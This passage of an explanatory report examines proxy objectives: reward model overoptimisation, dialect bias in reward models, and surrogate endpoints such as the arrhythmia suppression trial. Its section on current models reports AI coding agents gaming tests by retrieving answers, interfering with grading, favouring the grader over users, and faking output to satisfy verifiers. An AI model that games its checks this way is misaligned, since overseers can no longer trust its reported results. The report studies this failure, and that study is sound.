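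Since the gold standard was itself a reward model, the experiment leaves out any mistakes people make when they judge responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not remove the fall.

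### Reward hacking in current models

Most of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that write software. The proxy is usually whether the code passes a set of tests, and the target is whether it does what it is supposed to do. An agent can pass the tests without doing the work if it finds the answers or interferes with the grading.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes looking for reward hacking in OpenAI's o3. On one set of tasks, staff first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the three kinds of task where they had found cheating. They found far more cases the second time because many attempts to cheat had failed. Counts based only on high scores miss these attempts and are therefore too low.

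*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's figures on whether instructions reduce reward hacking. With the original prompt, 80 per cent of runs involved reward hacking. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer intended, the rate was 95 per cent. Rogero also reports two measurements from 2026. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80 per cent of attempts at one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had retrieved a known answer for 63 per cent of the successful solutions. Cursor used another AI model as the judge, so that figure contains some measurement error.

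In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, after cutting off the internet and removing later versions of the code so that there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. These attempts could not raise a score, so they are evidence that the models already had this habit before the test. Gui argues that they learned it in training environments where answers leaked. This is plausible, but the test did not include the training.

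Rogero describes more direct evidence about training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, taught o3 that what its users wanted differed from what its grader rewarded. The model tended to favour the grader, and more strongly as training went on. In another case, a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality happened to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned them more, and OpenAI then used some of those responses to train later models, which made the problem worse.

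Teaching a model good character beforehand may not prevent reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that a small OpenAI model with such training still learned to hack rewards when it practised on coding tasks that allowed cheating.

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as systems became more capable, but recent results are mixed. According to Rogero, more capable models generally cheated more on two benchmarks, each with one company's models as an exception, but cheated less on a third. Task difficulty may matter as much. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models, and some that behaved well on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

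### How far a good correlation protects

If nearly every proxy is hackable, a developer needs to know how far one can safely be optimised. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. A traffic engineer, for example, picks average speed because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The paper therefore requires only that the proxy have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward under a *reference policy*, such as the chatbot before training. It counts a policy as reward hacking if, after training on the proxy, the policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

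Their main theorem gives a minimum for the true reward after training. To derive it, rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Call the rescaled proxy Z̃ and the rescaled true reward Z. We can then write

Z̃ = rZ + U,

where U is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, U averages zero, is uncorrelated with Z and has variance 1 − r².

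Now average both sides over the new policy's responses. Let Δ̃ be the gain in the rescaled proxy and Δ the gain in the rescaled true reward. Then Δ̃ = rΔ + E_new[U], which rearranges to

Δ = (Δ̃ − E_new[U]) / r.

A developer can measure Δ̃ but not E_new[U], the amount by which training has shifted the residual. It is possible to limit that shift, however. Let w be the new probability of a response divided by its old probability. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

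E_new[U] = E_ref[(w − 1)U] ≤ √(E_ref[(w − 1)²] · E_ref[U²]) = √(χ² · (1 − r²)).

Here χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²] is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies. It is zero if training changes nothing, and it becomes very large if training makes rare responses common. Substituting this limit gives the theorem:

Δ ≥ (1/r) · [Δ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

It applies as long as the new policy never gives a response that was impossible under the old one.

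In the example of the chatbot that sometimes fabricates, the reward model is right about 998 of every 1,000 responses before training, so its scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the true reward. At β = 1, the score has risen by 1.40 standard deviations and χ² is 13.2. The term for the residual is 0.426 × √13.2 = 1.55, which is larger than the gain in score, so the theorem no longer rules out harm.

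| Optimisation pressure β | χ² | Lowest true reward the theorem allows | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 13 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 424 | −4.76 | −4.53 |

A correlation of 0.9 guarantees that the true reward improves at β = 0.5, when the chatbot is still close to its starting policy. By β = 1 the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward has fallen almost as far as the theorem allows. The correlation describes the starting policy's responses, which by then are a poor guide to the chatbot's current ones.

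The theorem suggests penalising χ² during training instead of the usual KL divergence, because χ² rises much faster when rare responses become common. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on a chatbot. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. The true reward was 16.37 before training and fell to 9.16 with no penalty. It rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and to 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them was small.

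In tasks with many steps, the penalty also has to cover the situations a policy leads to. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall with geometry. They represent each policy as a point in a solid with flat faces. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it gets.

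If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. Eventually it hits a face, where the frequency of some action has fallen to zero and can't fall further. It can then gain more proxy reward only by sliding along the face, which may reduce the true reward. Each further face changes the policy's direction again, with the same risk. Similarly, the chatbot gains at first by giving fewer poor responses. Once these are scarce, its score can rise much further only through fabrications.

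Karwowski and colleagues generated thousands of small artificial tasks, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. This shows that the fall is neither rare nor inevitable, but the percentage depends on how they generated the tasks and is not an estimate for real systems.

They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle θ between the two rewards, and it ends training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below a threshold proportional to sin θ. Laidlaw's theorem has the same form. A correlation r is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is the sine, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only while the gain in proxy reward per unit of √χ² stays above that sine. The stopping rule prevented every fall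 in the experiments, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task, because a rule that stops early enough to be safe in the worst case stops too early in most others.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Even a tiny error can be disastrous if a system can repeat it indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state task. The system spends most of its time in a waiting state, where it earns nothing. Occasionally it gets the chance to move to a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point. From there it can move to the goal, where it earns a large reward, and then return to waiting.

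Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each wait lasts 100 steps on average. A system that always moves on earns about 0.97 points per step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct everywhere except in the preparatory state, where it gives 5 points instead of −1. When the system always moves on, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.998, and the system earns about 1.03 proxy points per step. But staying in the preparatory state forever earns 5 proxy points per step, so a system that maximises the proxy will stay there and lose 1 point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result in this task.

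The standard method of learning rewards from people's choices can cause this error. It assumes that those choices reflect only how good each situation is in itself, but people often choose something for what it leads to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also take the future into account, the method can learn to reward a situation for what it may lead to, even with unlimited data. The learned reward is then wrong, unlike in goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

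The paper proves severe harm only for the three-state task. It predicts similar trouble wherever a system can reach the real goal only occasionally but can return to a promising intermediate step any number of times.

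## Can one error model describe both failures?

A biased cost label and a faulty chatbot reward both cause harm through the error e, the proxy minus the target. Two short results show which feature of e matters in each case. This report derives both using only definitions already given, though work on reinforcement learning contains close precedents for the result about policies.

### Two results from one definition

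The first result is the hospital's problem, written for any two groups a and b. If a score is calibrated to the proxy, then at every score s

E[Y* | s, a] − E[Y* | s, b] = E[e | s, b] − E[e | s, a].

If cost equals need in group a and need minus 2 in group b, then two patients who both score 5, one from each group, have needs of 5 and 7. The difference in need (a minus b) is −2, and so is the difference in error.

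For a chatbot, let π̂ be the policy with the highest average proxy reward and π* the one with the highest average true reward. Any policy's proxy reward is its true reward plus its average error, J(π, R̃) = J(π, R) + E_π[e], where the average covers the responses that this policy gives. Writing this out for both policies and subtracting gives the true reward lost by optimising the proxy:

J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R) = (E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]) − (J(π̂, R̃) − J(π*, R̃)).

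The last bracket is the amount by which π̂ beats π* on the proxy. It can't be negative, because no policy has a higher proxy reward than π̂. Therefore

J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R) ≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e].

Suppose a plain answer has a true reward of 5 and a proxy reward of 5, while a padded answer has a true reward of 4 and a proxy reward of 6. Training picks the padded answer and loses 1 point of true reward. The proxy's errors on the two answers are 0 and 2, so the bound allows a loss of up to 2. If training includes the usual penalty for straying from the starting policy, the same bound holds as long as we also subtract the penalty from the true reward.

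Both harms require differential error, but the calibration result is stronger because it is an equation, while the policy result is only an upper limit. If the padded answer had scored 4.8, its error would still have been larger, but training would still have picked the plain answer. When training picks the top-scoring answer, an error does harm only if it is large enough to reverse a real difference in quality.

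The policy bound also covers the hospital, because deciding who gets a place is an action. For example, the hospital might have one free place and two candidates. The patient from group a has a need of 6 and a cost of 6, and the patient from group b has a need of 7 and a cost of 5. If the hospital chooses by cost, it takes the patient from group a and meets 1 less unit of need than it could have. The two patients' errors differ by 2. The loss and the difference in errors are the same as for the padded answer.

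### Four kinds of error

The two settings agree on some kinds of error and disagree on others.

| The error | Patients competing for places | Answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Is constant | The same patients get in | The same answer wins |
| Is independent noise | It averages out of predictions, but not out of choices based on the raw measurement | Worse answers sometimes win |
| Depends only on the person or prompt | Places go to the wrong people | The same answer wins |
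| Depends on the action | The programme looks better or worse than it is | Overrated answers win |

A constant error, such as a flat fee on every patient's bill, cancels in both subtractions. The hospital admits patients by percentile, so the fee would not change whom it admits. But a constant error can matter when an agent acts over many steps. If the reward is 0.1 too high at every step, a policy that takes more steps collects more of the error, which gives the agent an incentive to take longer than necessary.

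**Independent noise** is harder to classify because its effect depends on how the measurement is used. When a model predicts a noisy label from other information, the noise averages out, because it is unrelated to that information. It may not average out when a hospital ranks patients by the noisy measurement itself. Suppose average need is 4 in group a and 6 in group b, and need within each group and noise both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A reading of 5 then implies an average need of 4.5 in group a and 5.5 in group b, because on average half of the gap between a reading and the group's average is noise. The noise has the same distribution for everyone, but among people with that reading it averages +0.5 in group a and −0.5 in group b. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites a related result by Gruber and colleagues, who showed that training on error-prone labels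 can cause systematic bias even when the individual errors have no pattern.

Training a chatbot also selects answers using the noisy measurement. Suppose two answers are worth 5 and 4, and the reward model has a fixed error on each, independently +2 or −2 with equal probability. The worse answer scores higher a quarter of the time, so the chosen answer is worth 4.75 on average, compared with 5 if the scores had no error and 4.5 if the choice were random. The chosen answer's error averages +1, although the noise averages zero, because a positive error makes an answer more likely to be chosen.

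Noise matters less if it is different each time. The evidence comes from training on problems with checkable answers, where a program called a *verifier* is meant to give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. Its average error is then ρ⁺ on wrong answers and −ρ⁻ on right ones. Preferring a wrong answer to a right one loses 1 point, so by the policy bound this can happen only if ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ is at least 1.

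*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes theoretical work that reaches the same condition by another route. The theory predicts that a model learns at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, and that learning reverses when that number is negative. In one experiment the survey covers, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and a model's score on a set of maths problems still rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent without the flips. But a Llama model collapsed at 30 per cent, where the theory predicts only slower learning, so the condition leaves something out.

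### Where the two cases part

Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a cooking prompt 3 points too low. All the answers to a given cooking prompt drop together, so the best one stays best. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced a way to train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, show that this holds under the usual penalty too. If we add an error f(x) that depends only on the prompt, the trained policy becomes

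π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β R(x, y)) · exp(β f(x)).

The last factor is the same for every answer y to prompt x, so it disappears when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1. It also cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so no comparison between two answers to the same prompt can reveal it. In statistical terms, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify differences in reward, but not its level.

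The error in the hospital's label is of this kind, since it depends on the patient and not on the hospital's decision. It still causes places to go to the wrong people, because patients compete for them. If the records understate the need of everyone in group b by 2, each of them ranks below some people in group a who are less ill. Prompts do not compete, because each one gets its own answer.

The difference depends on what the system compares, not on whether the field is medicine or chatbots. If a doctor used the cost label to choose between two treatments for one patient, an error of −2 under both treatments would do no harm. A company that sent its lowest-scoring conversations to human reviewers would be comparing prompts, and conversations about cooking would fill the queue. So the same conditions determine harm in both fields only if we classify an error by the options it affects differently,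 rather than by whether it is about a person or a prompt.

Some errors that seem to depend only on the prompt also depend on the answer. A wrong answer key makes the reward too high for one wrong answer and too low for the right one. Gupta and Joshi report a study that trained a model on answer keys drawn from its own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A verifier that rejects every answer in some subject also has an error that depends on the answer, −1 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) note in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a model then has nothing to learn from in that subject.

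Errors that depend only on the situation also stop being harmless when the system's actions affect which situations arise. In a long conversation, each message from the user depends partly on the chatbot's last reply. If the reward runs too high whenever users are cheerful, training favours replies that cheer them up, whether or not those replies help. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) cites a 1999 proof of which additions to a reward are safe in such tasks. The safe additions have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, Φ assigns a number to each state and γ discounts the future. Over a whole run these terms cancel, leaving only the number for the starting state, which no policy can change. Without further knowledge of the task, no other additions are guaranteed to be safe.

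### Errors that depend on the action

Real reward models often have errors of this kind. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models favour phrasing typical of familiar language models, regardless of the answer's quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies prompts in which the user states a false belief. It compares the average rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them, and shows how a bias in people's choices between such answers can lead training to amplify agreement.

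Egashira and colleagues tested different kinds of error by training small language models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier whose mistakes they controlled. Moderate random mistakes delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. But when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model finished with an accuracy of 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct verifier. It had learned to write code and make up the output. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The model put the word in front of its ordinary working, and once the verifier accepted nearly every answer, the model had little left to learn from.

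One verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and another accepted errors in only one direction. The second verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse performance, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The policy bound fits this result, since a right answer in Chinese had no error and remained the best option. (An English-speaking user might disagree, but the experiment's target was correct arithmetic.)

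The hospital equivalent is an error that enrolment changes. Suppose the programme reduces a patient's need from 7 to 5, but the extra appointments add 3 to the bill. The cost label rises from 7 to 8, and a hospital that judged the programme by costs would conclude that it makes people sicker. A trial has the same problem if its judges are more accurate in one arm than in the other.

### Dialect in reward models

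A reward model that misjudges one group's language could produce both harms at once. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 17 reward models. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. The items are mostly in White Mainstream English. They translated them into African American Language (AAL, which other papers call AAE or AAVE) using grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked. The rules are meant to preserve meaning, so a good reward model should still prefer the better reply.

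All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American Language (AAL) than in mainstream English, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the worst cases. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In mainstream English, a reward model scored the reply that refused higher, but in AAL it scored the reply that gave a PIN higher.

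This could cause both harms. Suppose a good answer is worth 5 and a poor one 4. The reward model scores both correctly in mainstream English, but in AAL it gives the poor answer 6. Training then gives mainstream speakers the good answer and AAL speakers the poor one. The policy bound applies separately to each group's prompts, so an error that reverses the ranking of two answers for one group causes a loss for that group alone. An audit that averaged over all users would show a small loss of quality, but might not reveal that it all fell on one group.

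Mire and colleagues also scored the same reply in both dialects. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. Even when the prompt was in AAL, every model scored a mainstream reply above an AAL one, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Training on such scores would push a chatbot towards mainstream English whichever dialect the user writes in. The fall in accuracy is a problem whatever AAL speakers want, but whether this push counts as an error depends on their preferences. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy than a standard one.

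The translations are the weakest part of the evidence. Linguistics students who spoke AAL rated the spelling rules at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised unnatural text rather than AAL itself. The researchers also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written and translated by people. Six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two showed no clear preference. These texts were mostly tweets, without prompts, and don't much resemble a chatbot's replies, but the results give little support to the idea that reward models score AAL lower wherever it appears.

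In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) had ten reward models score the same correct answer to a reasoning problem with the problem written in standard American English and then in AAL. Eight showed an average gap, but the gaps were small and changed direction with the task. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in standard English, and answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in AAL. By Rafailov's result, even a large gap of this kind would not affect training if it applied equally to every answer to a prompt. Elle scored only one answer per problem, so we can't tell from this test whether the gap applies equally.

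The changes of direction matter for auditors because opposite errors can cancel in an average. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found the same problem with stereotypes. A reward model can avoid some stereotypes and reinforce others, and an overall bias score hides this. They also found that good results on standard benchmarks did not reliably indicate low social bias.

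In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models through their training to see what happens to the chatbot itself. They wrote each request in several varieties of English and measured how far the replies moved towards the user's own. One model moved 17 per cent of the way towards a user's British spelling before preference training and 6 per cent afterwards. For AAL grammar, the figure started at only 2 per cent and fell to almost nothing. So nearly everyone gets standard English, which looks like equal treatment.

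But Kou and colleagues also measured which replies the preference training had made more likely. After they adjusted for length and for how likely each reply already was, training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) in all ten families. This evidence is only suggestive, because they chose that test after the study began. Their preregistered test found an effect in the same direction in nine families, but the effect was statistically clear in only two.

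None of these studies trained a chatbot on a biased reward model and then measured the quality of the answers AAL speakers received. The claim that a single error causes both harms is therefore a prediction based on the policy bound and the drop in accuracy, and nobody has yet observed the whole process.

### The objection that this is bookkeeping

Both results follow from defining e as the proxy minus the target, so they hold for any proxy and any target. No experiment could refute them, and they can't be evidence that hospitals and chatbots share a mechanism. A critic could add that e includes everything that might be wrong with a proxy, so tracing a harm to e explains very little. No one can calculate e without the target, and Guerdan and colleagues point out that any account of how a label relates to its target must rest on assumptions.

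The objection is correct, but the accounting is still useful. It implies that a proxy's average error is the wrong thing to audit. The arithmetic experiments support this, because a developer who chose between the two tolerant verifiers by their initial error rates would have chosen the worse one. The accounting also identifies errors that are safe to ignore when choosing an answer but not when allocating places, which can't be learned just from observing that both problems involve a proxy.

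Similar breakdowns of error have led to practical methods. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) divides the reward lost by a policy learned from a fixed set of past records into three parts. One part comes from spurious correlation, where an action looks good by chance and the policy chooses it as a result. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains how pessimism can remove this part by lowering the estimated value of actions that the records contain little information about.

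*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) introduces a distance between two reward functions that ignores certain differences that can never change the best policy. A plain average of e would count those differences as errors. The distance limits how much reward a policy that is optimal for one function can lose under the other, and in the paper's experiments it predicted how well training would go.

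Nothing in the algebra makes one pattern of error more likely than another. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a simple example in which a reward looks predictive during training, but RLHF still lowers the share of acceptable answers. A strong correlation with the true reward limits such losses only while the policy stays close to its starting point. How often real labels and rewards have the harmful kind of error depends on how hospitals bill, how police make arrests and how people judge answers, so measuring it requires data on all three.

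## Why can a proxy that tracks the goal still point the wrong way?

Medical researchers use surrogate endpoints mainly because the outcomes that matter are slow or rare, and trials that measure them have to be long, large and expensive. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, adds that some outcomes are uncomfortable or invasive to measure. For example, a blood test might spare a child with fatty liver disease a biopsy.

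*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes two drugs that US regulators approved because they improved a surrogate. The diabetes drug Jardiance improved blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it. A drug can even improve the surrogate while harming the patient.

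### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that could suppress them, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives.

A large American trial set out to answer this. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 clinical centres began assigning patients in June 1987. Patients qualified if they had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while doctors recorded their heart rhythm. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent entered the main comparison, as about three-quarters of the first 2,309 patients did. The investigators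 then randomly assigned them to a drug that had worked for them or to a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the surrogate, the rate of extra beats, in everyone in the comparison.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

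| Cause of death | On a drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. Others followed a second heart attack, after which 11 patients on a drug died of shock, compared with 3 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so tracking these milder problems would not have revealed the danger. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths.

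The trial continued with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the entry rules to select patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. In August 1991 they stopped this part early, again because of excess deaths.

### Prentice's criterion

Extra heartbeats did predict death, so a stronger correlation would not have exposed the problem. Prentice proposed a stricter standard while the trial was still running. A measurement would count as a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

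To check this, he asks whether a patient's treatment says anything about their risk that the surrogate does not already reveal. With Y for the surrogate, Y* for the true outcome and T for the treatment, the criterion is

P(Y* | Y, T) = P(Y* | Y).

Prentice's own version follows the surrogate and the outcome over time. He also requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, which is the only requirement that a correlation can meet.

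Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a drug makes extra beats rare in most patients but is also toxic.

| | Patients with rare extra beats | Risk of death if beats are rare | Risk of death if beats are frequent | Overall risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20% | 4% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Drug | 80% | 12% | 18% | 13.2% |

Among both treated and untreated patients, those with rare extra beats are 6 percentage points less likely to die than the others. An analyst who knew the risks only for untreated patients would expect the drug to reduce deaths to 5.2 per cent. Instead deaths rise to 13.2 per cent, because the drug adds 8 points to everyone's risk. The criterion fails because two patients with equally rare extra beats have different risks if only one of them takes the drug.

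The criterion applies to a particular set of treatments, so no measurement is a good surrogate in general. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Even a natural surrogate can be hard to define. Researchers who wanted to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths needed a definition of "advanced" that met two conflicting requirements. It had to be broad enough that the cancers it left out were rarely fatal, but strict enough that, once a woman had an advanced cancer, her risk of death was the same whether or not she had been screened.

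Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his standard. He cites a large trial that reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without producing the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Years of high risk may do damage that later improvement doesn't fully repair.

The same equation can describe a biased label if two groups of patients replace the two treatments. It then requires patients with equal costs to be equally ill, whichever group they belong to. This is essentially the test of calibration on the target, which the hospital algorithm failed. VanderWeele and Li's condition for non-differential error does the reverse, comparing the measurements of people whose true values are equal.

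A proxy can also meet the criterion and still lead to harm, as with the chatbot that sometimes fabricates. The formula for ideal training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Training therefore doesn't change the relative probability of two responses to the same prompt with the same score, and the average true reward at each score stays the same. So once we know a response's score, we learn nothing more about its true reward from knowing whether the chatbot has been trained. But strong optimisation makes the average true reward far worse.

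Training on the score can lower true reward because the two don't always rise together. True reward rises from −1 to 1 as the score does, but it is −5 at a score of 5, where strong training moves most responses. If responses with higher scores were always better on average, ideal training could not lower the true reward for that prompt. Real training doesn't match this ideal exactly, and it may also change how a given score relates to true reward.

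### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of failure the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the true outcome. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate satisfies several formal criteria, including ones stricter than correlation. The directions of the first two effects therefore don't determine the direction of the third.

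Many later papers use a looser definition that only requires the surrogate to be positively associated with the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and summarises three ways the paradox can arise, which VanderWeele set out in 2013.

A proxy can point the wrong way when a treatment also harms the goal directly, as the toxic drug does in the invented example. The drug lowers the risk of death by 3.6 points by making extra beats rarer, but its toxicity raises the risk by 8 points. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) explains that it matters whether the toxicity is related to the surrogate. If it isn't, a larger improvement in the surrogate still predicts longer survival, even though the toxicity takes away part of the benefit. But if the risk of fatal toxicity grows in proportion to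 the benefit, improving the surrogate may not help patients at all.

Another route is a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose robust patients have a surrogate of 2 and an outcome of 3, while frail patients have 0 for both, so that a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome. Suppose also that the surrogate itself does harm, and each extra unit lowers the outcome by 1. A treatment that raises everyone's surrogate by 1 will then make everyone worse off. The association was positive only because robustness raised both numbers. (By Chen and colleagues' stricter definition this case wouldn't count, because the surrogate's own effect is negative.)

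A randomised trial does not remove this problem, because it randomises the treatment and not the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes a related criticism of Prentice's criterion, which ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from setting that value by experiment.

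The paradox can also arise when a treatment moves the surrogate in the wrong people. This needs neither a direct effect nor a common cause:

| Share of patients | Effect of treatment on the surrogate | Effect of each unit of surrogate on the outcome | Effect of treatment on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 40% | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Average | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Both averages that a researcher might check are positive. Raising the surrogate would greatly help 40 per cent of patients, but the treatment doesn't affect it in them. It raises the surrogate only in the other 60 per cent, who are harmed. Write a for a patient's change in the surrogate and b for the effect of each unit on that patient's outcome. The average effect of treatment is then

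E[ab] = E[a] E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The product of the two averages is 0.36, and adding the covariance of −0.96 gives a total of −0.6. The covariance is negative because the treatment changes the surrogate most in the people who benefit least from the change.

A direct toxic effect is the simplest explanation for the extra deaths in the arrhythmia trial, and the deaths from shock after a second heart attack are some evidence for it. A common cause is also plausible, since a damaged heart might produce both extra beats and sudden death. That would explain why suppression failed to save lives, but it would explain the extra deaths only if suppressing the beats was itself dangerous. The last of these routes is hard to fit, at least in this simple form. Every patient in the comparison had responded to a drug, so there was no unresponsive group whom suppression would have helped. The trial could not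 show which explanation is right, because it randomised patients to drugs and had no way to suppress the beats without one.

### The same routes for labels and rewards

If the surrogate and the outcome are on the same scale, the treatment's effect on the surrogate minus its effect on the outcome equals the difference in average error between the two arms. In the last example, this difference is 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2. For the paradox to occur, the difference must be larger than the apparent improvement, since a smaller one would only exaggerate a real benefit.

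The same arithmetic holds when a change of policy replaces the treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking starts from a proxy that is correlated with the true reward, and it is very close to the looser form of the paradox.

The table gives hypothetical examples of each route. The hospital treats low bills as a sign of good health, and the chatbot's reward model scores longer answers as better.

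| Route | Hospital that aims for low bills | Chatbot that earns points for length |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful direct effect | A cheaper drug lowers bills but has dangerous side effects | Training adds useful detail but also teaches the chatbot to repeat users' mistakes |
| Common cause | Healthy people have low bills, but cutting care makes sick people sicker | Knowledgeable writers give longer answers, but padding makes an answer worse |
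| Proxy moves in the wrong cases | Cuts fall on patients who need care and miss those who get too much | Answers to simple questions get longer, while answers to hard ones stay too short |

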